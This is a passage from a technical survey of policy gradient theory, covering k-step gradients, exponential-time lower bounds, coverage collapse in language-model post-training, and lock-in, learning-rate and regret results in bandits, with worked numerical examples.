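DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to make deviations last. They treat a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies, which prescribe one fixed action in each state. The agent draws one of these, follows it for *k* steps, and then draws again. With k = 1 this is an ordinary random policy. In the two-state example, the agent draws always-right with probability θ and always-left otherwise, and the cost becomes

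$$J_k(\theta)=5.4-4.2\,\theta+\frac{3\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

The first two terms form a straight line from 5.4 down to 1.2. The last term adds a hump, which is the extra cost of switching between the two policies mid-episode. The hump shrinks as *k* grows because longer commitments mean fewer switches.

| Steps per draw, *k* | Cost of *k* right moves from the left state, then always left | Slope of J_k at always-left |
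|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | +7.80 |
| 2 | 5.84 | +1.13 |
| 3 | 5.07 | −1.05 |
| 4 | 4.46 | −2.12 |

The trap disappears at k = 3, although moving right three times from the left state still gives a slightly lower return than staying. Episodes that start on the right make up the difference, because moving right three times there raises the return by 2.93. The smallest k that removes the trap is 4 in the grid and 3 for the two agents with numbers.

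The *k-step policy gradient* is the gradient of this modified objective. It has the same form as the ordinary one, with the action value replaced by the cost of following the drawn policy for *k* steps and then returning to the current mixture. DeWeese and Qu prove that at any critical point of the modified objective, a policy drawn from the mixture costs on average at most

$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max}$$

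more than the best deterministic policy in the class, where g_max is the largest cost of a single step. Gradient descent approaches this guarantee at a rate of 1/T in the number of iterations T, provided that the objective is smooth. The bound contains no distribution mismatch coefficient, so it also covers tasks with a single starting state.

The bound in the example, 80 × 0.8^*k*, is loose. It first rules out the always-left policy at *k* = 14, although *k* = 3 is enough. The method also needs more computation as *k* grows, because each evaluation follows a drawn policy for *k* steps. In the limit, it has to evaluate every deterministic policy in full. Two agents with three positions each already have 576 joint policies in one of DeWeese and Qu's simulations, and a task of twenty binary choices has about a million. DeWeese and Qu leave large-scale experiments, and the case of unknown rewards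 and transitions, to future work.

### A chain in which each state waits for the ones below

Separate parameters and a broad start distribution remove the bad local optima, but they do not guarantee that gradient ascent arrives in reasonable time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved this for the softmax policy with one number for each state and action. For every discount factor γ between 0.96 and 1 they construct an environment with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1. Episodes start in a state drawn uniformly from the state space S, and the initial policy is uniform as well. With exact gradients and a constant step size α below (1 − γ)²/5, gradient ascent needs at least

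$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations to bring the average distance from the optimal value down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and the theorem requires |S| to be at least c₃/(1 − γ)⁶ for a third constant. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the growth is doubly exponential.

The distribution mismatch coefficient is not a problem here, since uniform starts keep it at or below |S|. Agarwal and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for such starts, but it does not contradict the result because it applies to policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. With a softmax policy, the gradient for an action carries an extra factor π(a|s). The gradient is therefore near zero for an action that the policy almost never chooses, even in a state that the agent visits constantly. This effect also appears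 in an upper bound for softmax policies that Li and colleagues quote, which contains the squared inverse of the lowest probability that any optimal action reaches during training.

Their construction drives that probability down step by step along a chain of states. Apart from some helper states, the states are numbered from 1 to H, where H is proportional to the effective horizon. The optimal policy is to step down the chain to the bottom, where the right action gives a reward of almost 1. In each state from 3 upwards, the agent can instead *exit*, for a reward of about 0.5, or *gamble*, which gives slightly less than exiting but has a small chance of moving the agent two states down instead of ending the episode. Stepping down is better than both only once the agent has learned to step down in the states below.

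Consider state *s* during training. As long as state s − 2 has not learned, stepping down from *s* gives the worst result of the three options, and its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of iterations *t*. When state s − 2 finally learns, gambling becomes attractive, because it sometimes leads there. Gambling then takes over nearly all the probability, at the expense of exiting and stepping down. The three logits in a state always add up to zero, so when the logits for exiting and for stepping down are both near −½ log *t*, the logit for gambling is near log *t*. The probability of stepping down is then of the order

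$$e^{-\frac12\log t-\log t}=t^{-3/2}$$

Stepping down becomes the best action in state *s* only after this. Its gradient is proportional to its probability, which is tiny, so the recovery takes a number of iterations proportional to the inverse of that probability, about t^1.5.

The learning time is therefore raised to the power 1.5 with every two states up the chain. If the bottom states take a million iterations to learn, the next pair takes about 10⁹, the pair after that 3 × 10¹³, and the following one 2 × 10²⁰, ignoring constant factors. The bottom states are themselves slow to learn because the construction contains many copies of them, and uniform starts give each copy only about 1/|S| of the visits. This is why |S| is the base of the exponential.

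Some changes to the algorithm remove the bound, and for others it is unknown whether the bound holds. The natural policy gradient does not have the factor π(a|s) in its logit updates. A result by Agarwal and colleagues, adjusted for rewards between −1 and 1, guarantees that it reaches an error of at most 0.07 in under 600,000 iterations at γ = 0.99, for any number of states. They also proved that gradient ascent takes polynomial time when regularised with a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. When Li and colleagues last revised their paper, in December 2022, nobody had a comparable finite-time analysis for ordinary gradient ascent with the more common entropy term. They also left open whether adaptive step sizes would avoid the slowdown.

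### The same trap in a single state

The probability of the best action can shrink in this way even in a bandit, where there is no sequence of actions to learn. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies policies near a *corner*, which take one inferior action almost every time. With exact gradients, the logit of each action changes at the rate π(a)A(a), its probability times its advantage. For example, a policy might take three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with probabilities 1%, 94% and 5%, for an average reward of 0.861.

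| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of the logit | Rate with negative advantages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.139 | +0.0014 | +0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | +0.039 | +0.0367 | +0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.761 | −0.0381 | −0.0019 |

The worst action pulls the average reward down to 0.861, so the middle action looks better than average. The policy takes the middle action far more often than the best one, so its logit rises 26 times as fast. The best action's probability drops by about 3% per step of size 1, even as the average reward goes up. That probability is lowest, at roughly 0.16%, after some 1,800 steps, when the worst action has become rare enough that the middle action no longer looks better than average. Recovering takes several thousand more steps. Without the worst action, the middle one would be slightly below average and the best action would gain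 probability from the first step.

Mei and Osband ran ordinary gradient ascent on these three rewards, starting from a policy that gave 94% probability to the worst action, 5% to the middle one and 1% to the best. It needed over 7,000 iterations, probably because the middle action's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, so the policy comes close to always choosing the middle action before it moves to the best one.

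Their remedy, the *delightful policy gradient*, multiplies each action's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, −log π(a), which is large for rare actions. In the limiting case, the method drops every action with a negative advantage, as in the last column of the table. The best action then gains slightly on the middle one. At less extreme settings the weight needs surprisal, because a weight based on advantage alone would shrink the contribution of bad actions by a constant factor however rare they became, and the trap would remain.

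For the limiting case with K actions, Mei and Osband prove an upper bound on the time until the best action catches up or the policy leaves the neighbourhood of the corner:

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{corner action})}{\pi(\text{best action})}$$

Here Δ is the reward difference between the two actions, and ε₀ is the probability that the initial policy gives to everything except the corner action. The best action must hold at least a 1/K share of ε₀. Mei and Osband describe this time as logarithmic. It is logarithmic in the ratio of probabilities, but the bound also contains 1/ε₀. With three actions, Δ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 10⁻⁶, the bound exceeds a billion steps. The weighting stops the trap from deepening, but the push from a rare action is still proportional to its probability. Mei and Osband also prove that the method converges to the optimum in bandits with distinct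 rewards. They prove the same for environments with a table of separate parameters, provided that every policy that gives all actions some probability visits every state at least a fixed minimum amount.

The guarantee fails with shared parameters, as their counterexample shows. Each episode leads to one of two situations with equal probability. One action earns 10 in the first situation and loses 100 in the second, while the other earns nothing in either. A single parameter sets the first action's probability in both situations. Ordinary gradient ascent drives that probability to zero, which is optimal. The method that drops negative advantages ignores the loss of 100 and settles at a probability of 1/11, for an average loss of about 4 per episode.

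The outcome was better in a test on a neural network that earned a reward of 1 for each handwritten digit it named correctly. Mei and Osband first trained the network to give one fixed wrong answer for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then let it learn from rewards for 10,000 steps. Over 100 runs per setting, ordinary policy gradient ended with more errors the longer the wrong training had lasted, while the error of the delightful version stayed flat. These runs used sampled rewards, so the results reflect sampling effects as well as the slow recovery described in the exact-gradient analysis.

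### Losing good answers while reward rises

In both Li and colleagues' chain and the corner experiments, the starting policy gives little help. A language model begins reinforcement learning in a better position, because training on human text has often made it able to produce good answers some of the time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask whether ordinary policy gradient preserves this head start. They treat a complete response as a single action, so each prompt is a separate bandit, and they measure a model's *response coverage* as

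$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where Y*ₓ is the set of optimal responses to prompt *x*. This is the average number of samples needed to draw an optimal response, so smaller values are better. In the three-action bandit above, it goes from 100 to roughly 600 before it improves.

Their Theorem 2.1 says that the loss can be far greater, even for a good starting model. For every error ε up to 1/64 there is a bandit with one prompt, rewards of at most 1, and a starting model with coverage of at most 6, so that at least one sample in six is optimal. The policy has a separate logit for each response. REINFORCE with exact gradients and any step size α up to 1/5 then passes through a policy with coverage

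$$C_{\pi_t}=\exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)\right)$$

before it comes within ε of the best reward for good. The number of steps it needs is at least of order C_{π_t}/(α√ε). The symbol Θ hides constant factors. If they were all 1, an error of 0.01 would correspond to a policy that produces an optimal response once in 22,000 samples. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. The expected reward rises throughout, so a learning curve would show early progress and then a long flat stretch.

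With a separate logit for each response and no penalty, the logit of an optimal response never falls, because its advantage is never negative. Its probability can shrink only if other logits rise faster, as in the three-action bandit. On the same problem, drawing 26 samples from the starting model and keeping the best would give an optimal response more than 99% of the time, without any training.

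### Why a penalty fails and a moving reference helps

Developers often add a penalty on the *KL divergence* (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the trained model and the starting model. Theorem 2.1 still holds with this penalty, whatever its strength, even though one might expect the penalty to protect the good responses.

The objective here is expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For training to end within ε of the best reward, λ has to be small, of order ε, because a strong penalty would hold the model near its starting point. The penalty changes the effective reward of a response to r − λ log(π/π_base), where π is the response's current probability and π_base is its probability under the starting model. If the probability has fallen by a factor F from its starting value, the effective reward rises by λ log F. With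 λ = 0.01, a thousandfold fall adds only 0.07, and a gain of 0.1 requires a 22,000-fold fall. The resulting gradient is also multiplied by the response's current probability, which by then is tiny.

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed starting model with a *reference policy* that moves. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the reference becomes the current policy, and the learner then maximises reward minus a strong penalty for leaving that reference. If it solves every round exactly, each response's probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled. This is the same update as the natural policy gradient makes in a bandit. After T rounds

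$$\pi_T(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{\,T r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

and the distance from the best reward is at most λ log(C_base)/T. An optimal response has the highest reward, so its probability never falls. A single round changes the policy only a little, but the changes add up.

Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors could accumulate. Theorem 3.1 gives a tolerance. If the KL divergence between each new policy and the exact solution of its round is at most

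$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

then the final policy is within λ log(2C_base)/T of the best reward. In addition, for most prompts every policy along the way produces optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did. With C_base = 6, λ = 1 and an error of 0.01, the theorem asks for 249 rounds with a tolerance of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and "most prompts" means at least 80% of them. The tolerance is far stricter than anything a practitioner would check.

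Corollary 3.1 shows that an actual algorithm can meet this tolerance. It is a version of PPO that has the moving penalty and no clipping. The number of gradient steps is at most of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}\,B^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and the number of samples is larger by a factor of about *d*. The corollary assumes a *softmax linear policy*, in which each response has a fixed list of *d* numerical features and training changes only the weights on them. The rewards must be a linear function of the same features, and B bounds the product of the feature and reward-weight sizes. This is a model of a network whose internal representations stay frozen. The strong penalty, λ = B, keeps the probability ratios between successive policies bounded, so the gradient stays informative within a round.

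The bounds separate the two methods only at small errors. If B and all hidden constants are 1, then at an error of 0.01 REINFORCE needs at least about a million steps, and the version with resets needs at most six million. At an error of 0.001, REINFORCE needs at least 8 × 10¹⁵ steps and the version with resets at most 6 × 10⁹. Huang and colleagues also ran both methods with exact gradients on a modified version of their bandit. REINFORCE stayed on a long plateau. The other method, which reset the reference every 100 steps, converged faster, and its coverage kept improving.

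Some developers already reset the reference. Huang and colleagues cite the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ProRL method, whose developers reported that a penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate the training objective and slow learning. The theory explains why resetting might help. But common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round, while the theorem requires each round to be solved accurately, so the guarantee does not apply to them as they stand. It also does not cover tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, because the analysis has only one decision per prompt.

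### How much a worst case says about ordinary problems

The researchers designed each hard problem for the claim they wanted to prove. Li and colleagues choose the environment after fixing the discount factor, and Huang and colleagues choose the bandit after fixing the error. On any one bandit with a unique best action, softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients eventually converges at a rate of 1/t. The time it takes to reach that rate depends on the rewards and initial probabilities, which the researchers chose to be unfavourable.

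The trap in the two-state example depends on the switching cost and the starting policy. If changing state cost 1 instead of 2, the slope at always-left would be −0.4 and gradient descent would leave it. The trap exists only when the switching cost is above about 1.05. It also catches only starts below θ = 0.325, and an initial policy with even odds goes straight to the best solution. DeWeese and Qu's other cases also use chosen costs and starting weights, and none measures how often similar numbers occur in robotics or games.

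The size of the environment is the greater obstacle in Li and colleagues' theorem. The statement leaves the constants unspecified, but the conditions in the proof imply more than 10⁴⁰ states. At γ = 0.96 the chain has at most four main states, and a chain of twenty needs γ above 0.99. These conditions are probably much stricter than necessary, and the mechanism may well slow learning in much smaller environments, but the theorem doesn't give an estimate of how much. All the lower bounds also assume plain gradient steps of a fixed, small size, whereas practitioners mostly use optimisers that rescale each parameter's step.

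There is direct evidence that the worst case does not always occur in language models. Huang and colleagues list training recipes, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that have no KL penalty and still improve reasoning. Those models may still have lost their optimal responses, because reward can rise while coverage falls. Testing for collapse would mean tracking both average reward and how often a model produces the best known answers to a fixed set of prompts during training.

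## Proofs with sampled rewards: settling on the wrong action

Softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients always converges to a bandit's best action, so premature commitment to a worse action comes from sampling. Bandits are the cleanest setting for studying this problem because the agent can try any action at any step, so only its own choices limit what it learns.

### One arm worth 1, the other worth 0.8

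Suppose a bandit has two actions, or *arms*. The better arm always gives a reward of 1 and the worse one always gives 0.8, so one draw of each would show which is better. The policy is a softmax over two logits that start at 0, and the step size is 1. When the rewards are known exactly, the natural policy gradient adds each arm's reward to its logit at every step. An agent that draws one arm at a time has to estimate both rewards from that draw. The standard method, *importance sampling*, divides the observed reward by the probability of the arm drawn and estimates the other arm's reward as zero. The estimate is right on average, because an arm drawn a tenth of the time has its reward multiplied by ten when it is drawn.

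Suppose the first draw, at even odds, gives the worse arm. Its logit rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which lifts its probability to 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)) = 0.832. If the agent draws it again, the logit rises by 0.8/0.832 = 0.96 and the probability becomes 0.928. The next values are 0.968, 0.986 and 0.994. The chance of drawing the worse arm every time is the product of these probabilities:

$$0.5\times0.832\times0.928\times0.968\times0.986\times0.994\times\cdots\approx0.36$$

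In more than a third of runs, the agent never draws the better arm, however long training lasts. Other runs switch arms once or twice and then also settle permanently on one, because the update gives a rare draw a large weight. For example, an arm with reward 1 drawn at probability 0.07 gains 14 on its logit in a single update. In total, about 45% of runs end on the worse arm, barely better than the 50% expected from choosing an arm by coin toss.

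The plain policy gradient, REINFORCE, updates differently on the same problem. It raises the drawn arm's logit by the reward times the probability of the other arm, and lowers the other logit by the same amount. As the policy becomes more certain of an arm, each further draw of that arm changes the policy less.

| Draws so far, all of the worse arm | Natural gradient: chance of such a run | Natural gradient: chance that the better arm comes next | Plain gradient: chance of such a run | Plain gradient: chance that the better arm comes next |
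|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.072 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.0063 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 6 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.030 | 0.0062 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 10⁻³⁴⁸ | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Let q_t be the probability of drawing the better arm at draw *t* when all earlier draws gave the worse one. The chance of never drawing the better arm is the product of all the factors 1 − q_t, which is above zero exactly when the sum of the q_t is finite. Under the natural gradient, q_t soon shrinks by a factor of about 0.45 per draw and the sum comes to 0.80, so there is a positive chance of never drawing the better arm. Under the plain gradient, q_t approaches 0.625/*t*. Since the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so does the sum of the q_t, and the better arm is eventually drawn with probability 1.

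Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that in any bandit with fixed positive rewards, the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to each arm, including the worst. In the same setting, they proved that the plain softmax gradient converges to the optimum in probability.

### How a baseline changes what the agent tries

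The natural gradient only partly causes the lock-in. Another cause is that all rewards in the example are positive, so every draw makes the drawn arm more likely, even if it is the worse one. If we subtract a baseline *b* = 0.9 from the reward, a draw of the worse arm adds (0.8 − 0.9)/0.5 = −0.2 to its logit, and a draw of the better arm adds 0.2. Every draw then makes the better arm more likely, so lock-in on the worse one is impossible.

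The baseline can affect which action a policy settles on, even when the variance of the gradient estimate stays the same. Textbooks present the baseline as a way to reduce that variance, since subtracting it leaves the average update to the policy unchanged. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared two baselines with equal variance, set 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimizes variance. They used a bandit whose three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best arm only 0.6% of the time. They ran the sampled natural gradient fifteen times with each baseline. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best arm. With the lower one, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the 0.7 arm. Some runs with the variance-minimizing baseline also failed.

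Chung and colleagues call the low baseline *committal*, because it makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took, and the high one *non-committal*. They prove that on this bandit the lowest-variance baseline leads to an inferior policy with positive probability, while another baseline with larger variance reaches the best arm with probability 1. The lowest-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, and then each draw of the middle arm makes that arm more likely, so the variance of the updates matters less here than how often they favor a worse arm.

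With a committal baseline, larger step sizes make runs more likely to settle on the wrong arm. With two arms that paid 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the share of runs that ended on the arm that paid 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22% over three increasing step sizes.

Practitioners usually subtract an estimate of the policy's current value from the reward. In the three-arm experiment this led every run to the best arm, sometimes slowly. With two arms and an exact value, the policy cannot settle on the worse arm, because that arm's reward is always below the policy's value and the better arm's is always above it. The protection is weaker with three arms. The starting policy in the experiment has a value of only 0.09, so at first the 0.7 arm's reward is far above the policy's value, and drawing that arm raises its probability.

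### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues turned the argument about sums into a test that applies to any such algorithm. Imagine that the agent draws arm *a* forever, and watch how fast the policy closes in on it. The *committal rate* is the largest power of 1/*t* at which the remaining probability shrinks:

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\left\{\alpha\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\right\}$$

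The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1 on every arm, while the natural gradient has an infinite rate because the probability left for the other arms falls exponentially. An algorithm can be certain to reach the best arm only if its rate on every inferior arm is at most 1, since the sum of 1/t^α is finite for any α above 1. This condition is not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy meets it with a rate of zero but learns nothing.

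The test also reveals a trade-off between speed and certainty. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient's error on a bandit shrinks exponentially, while the plain gradient's shrinks as 1/*t*. To approach the best arm faster than 1/*t*, an algorithm needs a committal rate above 1 on that arm. If it can't tell the best arm from the others, it commits to an inferior arm just as fast. Mei and colleagues prove that such an algorithm either is sure to converge to the best arm, but no faster than 1/*t*, or has a chance of converging faster and a chance of settling on an inferior arm.

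The theorem covers algorithms that commit equally fast to the best arm and to at least one other, and that are most likely to draw the best arm when every earlier draw was also of that arm. A baseline between the two highest rewards, like the 0.9 in the two-arm example, avoids the trade-off. Choosing one requires knowing roughly what reward the best arm gives, which is most of what the agent is trying to learn. The paper left open whether an algorithm could learn enough from its own samples to avoid the trade-off. The rewards are noise-free throughout, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the agent chooses which arms to sample.

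Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why results with PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) vary so much between random seeds, since both derive from the natural gradient. The explanation is plausible but untested. Practical versions average over large batches, subtract a learned baseline and limit the size of each update, and all three should make lock-in rarer than in the two-arm example. The remedy that follows from the theory is to run several copies and keep the best. With a failure rate of 45%, the chance that six independent runs all end on the worse arm is under 1%. Six runs take little compute for a bandit, but a lot for a large neural network.

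### Certain convergence, with no deadline

The plain softmax gradient has stronger guarantees. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that it converges to the best policy at a 1/*t* rate with a constant step size (learning rate). They attribute this partly to a "weak exploration" built into the update, which stops any action's probability from falling faster than 1/*t*. Their proof needs a very small step size, but Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, removed that restriction. They proved that the algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, even with noisy rewards, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward.

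The proof works by contradiction. If the agent drew only one arm infinitely often, the probabilities of the other arms, summed over time, would be finite. That sum also limits how far the favoured arm's logit can climb, because each draw raises it in proportion to the probability left for the others. With every logit bounded, every arm's probability would stay above some positive minimum, and the agent would keep drawing all of them. So the agent must draw at least two arms infinitely often. A similar argument shows that the best arm is one of them. The worst of these arms has a mean reward below the policy's average, so its logit cannot keep rising, and it could never get far enough above the best arm's logit for the agent to stop drawing the best arm.

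The argument does not limit how long the agent may go without trying the best arm. If the learning rate in the two-arm example is 10 instead of 1, a first draw of the worse arm widens the gap between the logits to 8 and cuts the better arm's probability to about one in 3,000. Every further draw of the worse arm lowers it again. After a million draws, 29% of all runs have still not tried the better arm. With a learning rate of 1,000, a first draw of the worse arm leaves the better arm with a probability of about 10⁻³⁴⁷. The theorem still guarantees that the agent will eventually try the better arm, but no computer could run long enough for that to happen.

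The simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same pattern. The bandit had four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a little noise. There were ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, all runs converged quickly. One run at a rate of 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best arm at the end. The successful runs at high rates converged faster than those at low rates, so large steps look better if only the best runs are considered. The paper also proves that the average loss per step shrinks about as fast as log(T)/T, but only from some finite time onwards, and it gives no bound on that time.

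### Learning rates and regret with two arms

Regret counts the draws that a limit theorem ignores. The best bandit algorithms have regret that grows like the logarithm of the number of draws *T*. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, asked when the softmax gradient achieves this with a constant learning rate η. For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, the answer depends on the *gap* Δ, the difference between the two average rewards. If η is slightly below Δ, regret is at most

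$$\frac{\log(1+4\eta\Delta T)}{2\eta}+\frac{\Delta}{2\eta\,(\Delta-\eta C_\eta)}$$

where C_η is a number close to 1 when η is small. For a gap of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and 20,000 draws, this comes to about 81. An agent that chose at random throughout would lose 1,000.

Slightly above the gap, the guarantee breaks down. The proof uses a better arm that pays +1 or −1, with an average of Δ, and a worse arm that always pays 0. A reward of 0 produces no update, so only the better arm's own payments can change the policy. If the agent happens to receive several more −1s than +1s early on, the better arm's probability can fall below 1/(2T), and then the agent will more likely than not never draw it again within *T* draws. Such a start is rare, but its probability falls only as a power of *T*, so the expected regret grows almost as fast as

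$$T^{\,1-\lambda/\eta},\qquad \lambda=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}\approx\Delta$$

At twice the gap this is about the square root of *T*, and at five times the gap about T^0.8.

Baudry and colleagues ran this kind of problem 10,000 times, with a gap of 0.1, noisy rewards on both arms and 20,000 draws per run. They counted the runs that did worse than choosing arms at random.

| Learning rate | Share of runs worse than random choice |
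|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.06% |
| Equal to the gap | 0.5% |
| Twice the gap | 3.6% |
| Five times the gap | 15.5% |

Most runs clearly succeeded or clearly failed. At a high learning rate, the successful runs lost less than at a low one, but the average does not show the minority of runs that hardly ever drew the better arm.

Setting the learning rate correctly therefore requires knowing the gap, or at least a lower bound on it, but an agent does not know the gap before it has learned. For two arms, a learning rate of √(log T / T), which depends only on the number of draws T, keeps regret to the order of √(T log T) whatever the gap.

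Baudry and colleagues prove that the learning rate must also shrink at least as fast as 1/K as the number of arms K grows, if regret is to stay logarithmic on every problem. The update to the best arm's logit is the same whether that arm has one rival or a hundred identical ones, so the policy commits at the same speed although it has far more arms to rule out. Standard bandit algorithms avoid this because they keep a separate count of how often they have tried each arm. Baudry and colleagues conjecture from these results that the critical learning rate is near 2Δ/K.

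### How noise picks a winner between near-equal arms

That conjecture seems optimistic for a bandit with two good arms and many bad ones. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a case in which the best arm has a mean reward of 1, the second has a mean reward of 1 − Δ for a small Δ, and the others always give 0. The rewards of the two good arms are noisy. The initial policy is uniform, so most of its probability is on bad arms.

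Consider the lead of the best arm over the second, measured as the difference between their logits. On average it changes at the rate

$$\eta\left[\pi_2\,\Delta+(\pi_1-\pi_2)\,R\right]$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two good arms and R is the policy's current expected loss per draw. The first term is the true advantage of the best arm, and it is tiny. The second is a feedback term. While the bad arms hold most of the probability, R is close to 1, and whichever good arm the agent draws more often pulls further ahead, like the middle action in the earlier three-action bandit. With exact gradients and a uniform start, the best arm leads from the first step and the feedback helps it. With samples, a few lucky payments can put the second arm ahead, and the feedback then works for the second arm.

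Lattimore's approximation for this opening phase shows where the critical learning rate comes from. The true difference between the arms contributes about 2Δ times a growing exponential to the lead, and randomness contributes about √η times the same exponential. Because both parts grow at the same rate, the ratio 2Δ/√η determines how often the better arm comes out ahead. With a gap of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the ratio is 0.2, and the worse arm comes out ahead about 42% of the time. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the square of the gap, the ratio is 2, and this happens about 2% of the time.

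By the time the bad arms have lost nearly all their probability, one of the two good arms has almost all of it and the other has almost none. The agent then faces a two-armed bandit in which the best arm may be the one with almost none. Lattimore proves that if the number of arms is at least of the order of log(n/Δ), where *n* is the number of draws, the expected regret is proportional to nΔ for every learning rate from a constant times Δ² up to a constant divided by the number of arms. Because this regret grows in proportion to *n*, there is a fixed probability that the agent does not find the best arm within the *n* draws.

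The number of arms matters because the feedback takes time to work, and a large group of bad arms keeps R high for longer. The effect did not seem to appear in simulations with only three arms. The proof concerns a continuous-time version of the algorithm, in which small random fluctuations replace individual draws, but in simulations with a gap of 0.002 the ordinary algorithm split between the two arms in the same way. The loss per draw is modest because the agent settles on an arm that is only Δ worse than the best, whereas in the two-arm lock-in it lost a fifth of the reward.

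There is a matching guarantee for very small steps. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves for the ordinary discrete algorithm that regret is at most of the order of k log(k) log(n)/η for *k* arms, as long as

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)}$$

Here Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps. With 20 arms, gaps of 0.01 and 1, and a million draws, the formula allows a learning rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is so small that the policy would barely move from uniform. If the hidden constant is 1, the regret bound exceeds ten billion, although regret cannot exceed a million in a million draws.

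### A follow-up that seems to disagree

In July 2026, Jia and Ouyang, in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved logarithmic regret for much larger learning rates. In the continuous-time version, with rewards of variance at most 1, it is enough for the learning rate to be below 2Δ_min divided by the number of arms, the threshold Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. A similar condition is enough for the discrete algorithm. When the gap is small enough, some learning rates satisfy this condition and also fall in the range where Lattimore proves linear regret.

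The two theorems are compatible because the newer one, by Jia and Ouyang, bounds regret by a logarithmic term plus a constant that does not depend on the number of draws but grows exponentially with the number of arms. For 20 arms, gaps of 0.01 and 1, and a learning rate at half the threshold, this constant is about 10⁴⁸. Lattimore's result requires the number of arms to be at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of draws, so with a fixed number of arms it stops applying once the run is long enough. An agent can therefore lose reward at a steady rate for a time exponential in the number of arms and have logarithmic regret after that. Jia and Ouyang list Lattimore's lower bound as logarithmic, which understates the difference between the results, since his theorem gives linear regret.

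They also prove that the continuous-time algorithm converges with probability 1 at any constant learning rate if all arms have different average rewards. They warn that this does not imply logarithmic regret, because in rare runs the algorithm can favor a worse arm for a very long time. The results of *Small steps no more* and of Baudry and colleagues are therefore compatible, because the agent never gives up an arm for good but may return to it too late to keep regret low.

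### Exploring actions is not exploring states

Some theorists conclude from results like these that on-policy methods need no separate exploration of actions. Jia and Ouyang write that in bandits the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is "naturally entailed by the policy gradient update". Li and Lan argued the same for problems with many states in *Policy Mirror Descent Inherently Explores Action Space* (2023), which studies a family of methods that includes the natural policy gradient. Using new ways of estimating action values from on-policy data, they proved that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows only as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, without any added exploration. Their result differs from the two-arm lock-in largely because of those estimates, since the sampled natural gradient was so erratic because it divided a single reward by a tiny probability.

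Their result for the version closest to the natural policy gradient assumes that every policy produced during training visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. This holds automatically in a bandit, but it fails in the corridor with the 0.1 reward once the policy learns to leave in room 1.

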